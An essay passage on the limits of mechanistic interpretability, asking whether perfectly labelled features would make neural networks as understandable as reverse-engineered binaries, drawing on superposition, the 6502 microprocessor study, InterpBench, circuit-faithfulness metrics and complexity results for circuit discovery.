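Olah makes the best argument that good features would be enough, or nearly enough. He points out that a parameter means nothing until someone knows what the two activations it connects stand for. Once researchers have divided the activations into understandable features, each parameter connects two features, and a reader can consider it on its own. A network may have hundreds of billions of parameters, but people often come to understand very large binaries, such as operating systems, so size alone shouldn't prevent them from understanding a network.

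Olah expects reverse engineering a neural network to be at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. He thinks variables matter more than modularity, the division of a program into fairly independent parts. A program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but he finds the idea of a program without meaningful variables "terrifying".

The step from good features to readable parameters is the weakest. It works if every feature has its own neuron, because the weight between two neurons is then the link between two features, but it fails when features overlap. The idealised pentagon network stores five features in two dimensions. Its ten weights produce 25 links, one from each feature to each output. Every feature has a link of 1.45 to its own output, 0.45 to each neighbour and −1.17 to each of the other two. The network's task is to copy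 each feature, so only the five links of 1.45 are useful and the other 20 are interference.

A researcher who read these links one at a time would conclude that feature 1 strongly inhibits features 3 and 4. If the labels were "plural noun" and "legal text", the researcher might be tempted to invent a reason for this. The weights can't be interpreted one at a time either, because changing a single weight can alter as many as nine of the links.

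Random directions overlap less in larger networks. In 4,096 dimensions, two of them typically have a dot product of about 0.016, so a real link of 0.5 would be easy to distinguish. But these small overlaps add up. With 100 features active at full strength, their combined interference with another feature is typically about 0.16. Perfect features would therefore make many strong links readable, but would leave many weak ones whose total effect still matters.

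Neurons that mix several features cause trouble even in tiny networks. The essay *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* describes a network that does modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2 if the clock has 12 hours. Researchers knew early on that the network represents each number by the sines and cosines of angles. To add two angles, it needs products of these, because

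cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

but a ReLU layer has no operation that multiplies two activations.

The original study checked every possible input and showed that the MLP block behaved as if it multiplied, without explaining how. The essay's author, who had worked on that study, later suggested that the neurons approximate two squares and subtract them, since

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

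A further study found that the layer approximates a trigonometric integral whose value is the right answer. Researchers needed three attempts to explain this one layer, even though the network was very small and its variables were understandable.

### A processor with known transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand completely. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

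They first imitated studies of brain damage by jamming one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for another 1,560, and stopped only one game for 186. These 186 transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be misleading to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

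Some transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they showed had no direct role in setting that brightness. An SAE latent's label can mislead in the same way if it predicts when the latent is active but doesn't describe what the latent does.

Jonas and Kording also used non-negative matrix factorisation, a relative of the SAE, to describe the activity of all the transistors as a sum of six patterns. They compared these patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns closely matched the processor's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method had found real variables of the machine, but they gave little insight into how it processes information.

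In the test closest to having the perfect list, Jonas and Kording used recordings from known modules, such as the instruction decoder, the registers and the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. They checked whether past activity in one module helped to predict later activity in another. This method correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator. But even with the right units and names, it got other connections wrong. It missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

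The study shows that exact knowledge of a machine's smallest parts is not enough to understand it, but it's less clear which side of the debate over the missing-basis thesis this supports. A transistor resembles a neuron more than a feature, and the methods failed to supply a vocabulary of adders and registers. Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. They also watched the chip only while it started games, and thought the damage experiments would have been far more meaningful if they had controlled the code it was running. libLISA had that control over the processors it analyzed, and recovered most of an instruction set. Jonas and Kording blame the methods rather than the chip, which seems right.

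### Transformers compiled from programs

Researchers can also build a transformer whose features and program they know in advance. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into a transformer's weights.

Two networks can behave the same way but use different mechanisms, and compiled networks make this easy to show. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) describes two programs that detect an "a" followed directly by a "b". One checks for the pair with a single rule. The other checks separately whether the previous symbol is "a" and whether the current one is "b", then combines the answers. When compiled into networks, the programs gave the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible strings of one to four symbols, so a researcher would have to look inside the networks to tell them apart.

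Compiled networks are poor stand-ins for trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features overlap. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known circuits, the sets of attention heads and MLP blocks that carry out a task. During training, they copied activations from the run on one input into the run on another, made the matching change in the known program, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed.

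An older form of this training altered only the parts inside the intended circuit, so a network could pass its tests even if parts outside the circuit also affected the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three nodes that compute 3x + 2, x and −x. The last two nodes cancel, so the network passes every test that changes only the first node, even though changing either of the others would also change the output. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also altering the parts outside the circuit and penalising any effect on the output.

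They then tested five automatic methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time as long as the output barely changes, clearly beat a method that learns which heads and blocks to keep. Edge attribution patching, which saves time by using gradients to estimate the effect of each removal, did poorly, but a version that averages gradients along a path rivalled ACDC. All five methods started with the right units, so their mistakes were in identifying which units the network used.

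A better search would not fix everything, because a wrong circuit can score higher than the right one on the usual measure. This measure, called faithfulness, is how closely the model's output matches the original when researchers replace all the signals outside the circuit. The replacements can be activations from another prompt, averages over many prompts, or zeros. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took known circuits from ten InterpBench networks and replaced some of their connections with an equal number of others. They scored the resulting circuits, then used separate prompts to measure how often each circuit reproduced the model's answers.

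Replacing activations with zeros gave the worst results. On one task, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In those cases, the higher-ranked circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. With activations from other prompts, the score ranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs of altered circuits in the wrong order, depending on the task. Among circuits that automatic methods found in ordinary language models, it ranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs in the wrong order.

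The replacements seem to be partly responsible. They feed the circuit inputs it would not normally receive, and a wrong circuit may happen to handle those inputs better. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the better circuit scored higher instead in 96 of them. Their measure of the better circuit isn't perfect either, because it also relies on replacing signals. But the known circuits matched their models' answers at least 97% of the time on this measure, so it's a reasonable check.

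### The cost of finding a circuit

There are also theoretical limits on how quickly any method can find circuits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that produces the network's output when all other neurons are removed. They prove that finding one below a given size, even for a single input, is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run of the network, but a network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets. No known method avoids an exponentially long search in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

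A circuit that has to work on every possible input is even harder to find, because just checking a proposed circuit may require going through all the inputs. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

The question in the study that is most like finding features is easy to solve. Given examples of a concept and counterexamples, an algorithm can quickly find every neuron that is active on all the examples and none of the counterexamples. This suggests that identifying which units respond to something may take less computation than finding which units produce a behaviour. However, the algorithm only considers individual neurons, so the result doesn't cover the search for unknown directions.

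Perfect labels would not change the theorems. Even if every neuron in the hardest cases had an accurate description, a search that had to succeed on all of those cases would take just as long. In practice, labels would help people guess where to look, and a good guess can make the search unnecessary.

The proofs cover the worst case for MLPs, with single neurons as units. Trained networks could have structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this but think the evidence so far is against it. They also propose a goal that takes less computation, which is to find a circuit that may contain unnecessary neurons but has at least one neuron known to be essential. A researcher can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC often works because it solves a problem like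 this.

These results don't show that networks are harder to understand than binaries. Any such network can be written as a program with one line per neuron, so finding the smallest sufficient part of a program is at least as hard in the worst case. Binary analysts rarely need the smallest part, and can stop once they find a function that does what they are looking for.

### Two explanations of one network

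Even a researcher who knows all the units and can test every input may find more than one explanation. Suppose a network has to output 1 when exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1. It has four neurons:

p = ReLU(a − b), q = ReLU(b − a), r = ReLU(a + b), s = ReLU(a + b − 1).

It outputs 1 if p + q + r − 2s is more than 0.5, and otherwise 0.

| a | b | p + q | r − 2s | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
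| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons p and q form a sufficient circuit that checks for a without b, or b without a. Neurons r and s form another, which counts the ones and cancels the count if there are two. Each circuit gives the right output on every input, and neither works after losing a neuron. Two researchers could therefore report different algorithms that have no neurons in common and both pass the usual tests.

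The researchers disagree only because each wanted a shorter description than the complete list of four neurons and their formulas. That list is exact, and using it means nobody has to choose between its halves. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a standard that neither short explanation would meet. It requires an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs, and each short explanation omits half of this network's activations. Under this standard, however, an explanation of a large network could become very long.

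Formal definitions of a good circuit don't remove the choice either. One influential study required circuits to be faithful, complete and minimal. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* found that under that study's definitions, a circuit can meet all three requirements even when a smaller one does too, and that removing components can make some incomplete circuits complete. Better definitions might reduce this ambiguity, but a network that does the same job in two ways will always have two partial explanations.

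### Computation without features

A perfect set of features may also be impossible to write down. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, accepts that networks represent many properties as directions, but disputes the stronger claim that a large enough set of understandable features would describe the whole computation.

Part of the objection is that some features may be hard to label. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and the counter's value doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had a similar feature, no set of example texts would reveal its meaning, and a researcher would have to understand the procedure that used it. A feature's role can also depend on the task. In small language models, the essay's author found latents that tracked whether a noun was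 singular or plural in one kind of sentence, although their top-activating examples suggested something narrower.

The essay also borrows an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a system can know something without representing it. A chess program may need to represent the board, but it can move knights correctly without representing the rule that they move in an L shape. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If every position had 30 legal moves, a search four moves deep would reach 810,000 positions. The reason for choosing one move over another would then be spread over the evaluations of all those positions, and no single variable would contain it.

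AlphaZero's search is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. People wrote it as ordinary code outside the neural network, and the essay says it would be surprising to find a literal tree search inside a language model. The code for such a search is also short and readable, even though its variables don't explain any particular move. Ordinary binaries also contain a lot of knowledge that is in the instructions rather than the variables. For example, a sorting program needs no variable that means "put the smaller number first", because an analyst can learn that rule from the instructions.

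The argument does show that the list of features would be incomplete in an important way, because it could account for every activation exactly and still omit information stored only in the network's weights.

The features could also be the wrong ones. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help to explain statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which its later computations use. A dictionary could summarize the activations perfectly but divide them differently from how the next layer does. Such a dictionary might still be useful. If a model classifies images of red eggs, blue eggs, red cubes and blue cubes, and its internals behave similarly within each group, a researcher can test four cases instead of every image. The essay on generic "features" defends this use, even when the groups aren't the model's own units.

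### After disassembly

A fair comparison has to start from a correctly disassembled binary. An analyst reading one instruction a second could read a million in less than 12 days, but would probably understand very little of the program. Compilers usually discard the names of variables and functions, so the analyst has to work out what each one is for. Olah reasonably remarks that people eventually understand large binaries, but he gives no figures for how long it takes or how complete the understanding is. Few analysts need to understand a whole operating system, because they usually have a narrower question, such as whether a program steals passwords.

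Narrow questions about a binary are much easier to answer because people designed the program. Programmers divide their work into functions that exchange a few values, so an analyst can study one function and ignore most of the others. Many functions come from standard libraries, and an analyst who recognises one doesn't have to analyse it again. A normal program opens files and contacts servers by calling the operating system through an interface that is usually documented, and these calls give the analyst a place to start.

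Knowing a program's purpose also helps. Someone who opens an email program expects to find code that reads addresses and checks passwords, and can search for it. Engineers have the same advantage with the 6502 chip. Jonas and Kording point out that engineers have a name for each module, know where it is and how its outputs depend on its inputs, and often know several other ways to build it. Neuroscientists, by comparison, still disagree about how to divide the brain into regions.

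Obfuscation shows how much a program's design helps people understand it. In one common technique, a tool breaks a function into small blocks, puts them inside one loop and adds a variable that selects the next block. The processor manual still defines every instruction, and a disassembler can still decode them perfectly. But the layout of the code no longer shows the order of the steps, so the function takes much longer to understand.

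Training doesn't directly reward a network for being organised in a way people can follow. Some parts are easy to follow anyway, such as the six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that prepare for a vowel after "an". Olah hopes researchers will be able to connect understandable features with larger modules. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* argues that without such modules, even a complete translation of a network into a program with understandable variables might not be enough to rule out dangerous behaviour. The program would be huge, and its parts could interact in ways nobody foresaw. Binaries have this problem too, since many security flaws come from interactions that the programmers missed even though they had the source code.

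Most binaries come from source code that people wrote, so somebody once understood at least each part of the program well enough to write it. Nobody wrote a network's algorithms, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi have to assume that people can understand the algorithms that let a network handle new inputs. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. A perfect list of features would not settle whether the conjecture is true.
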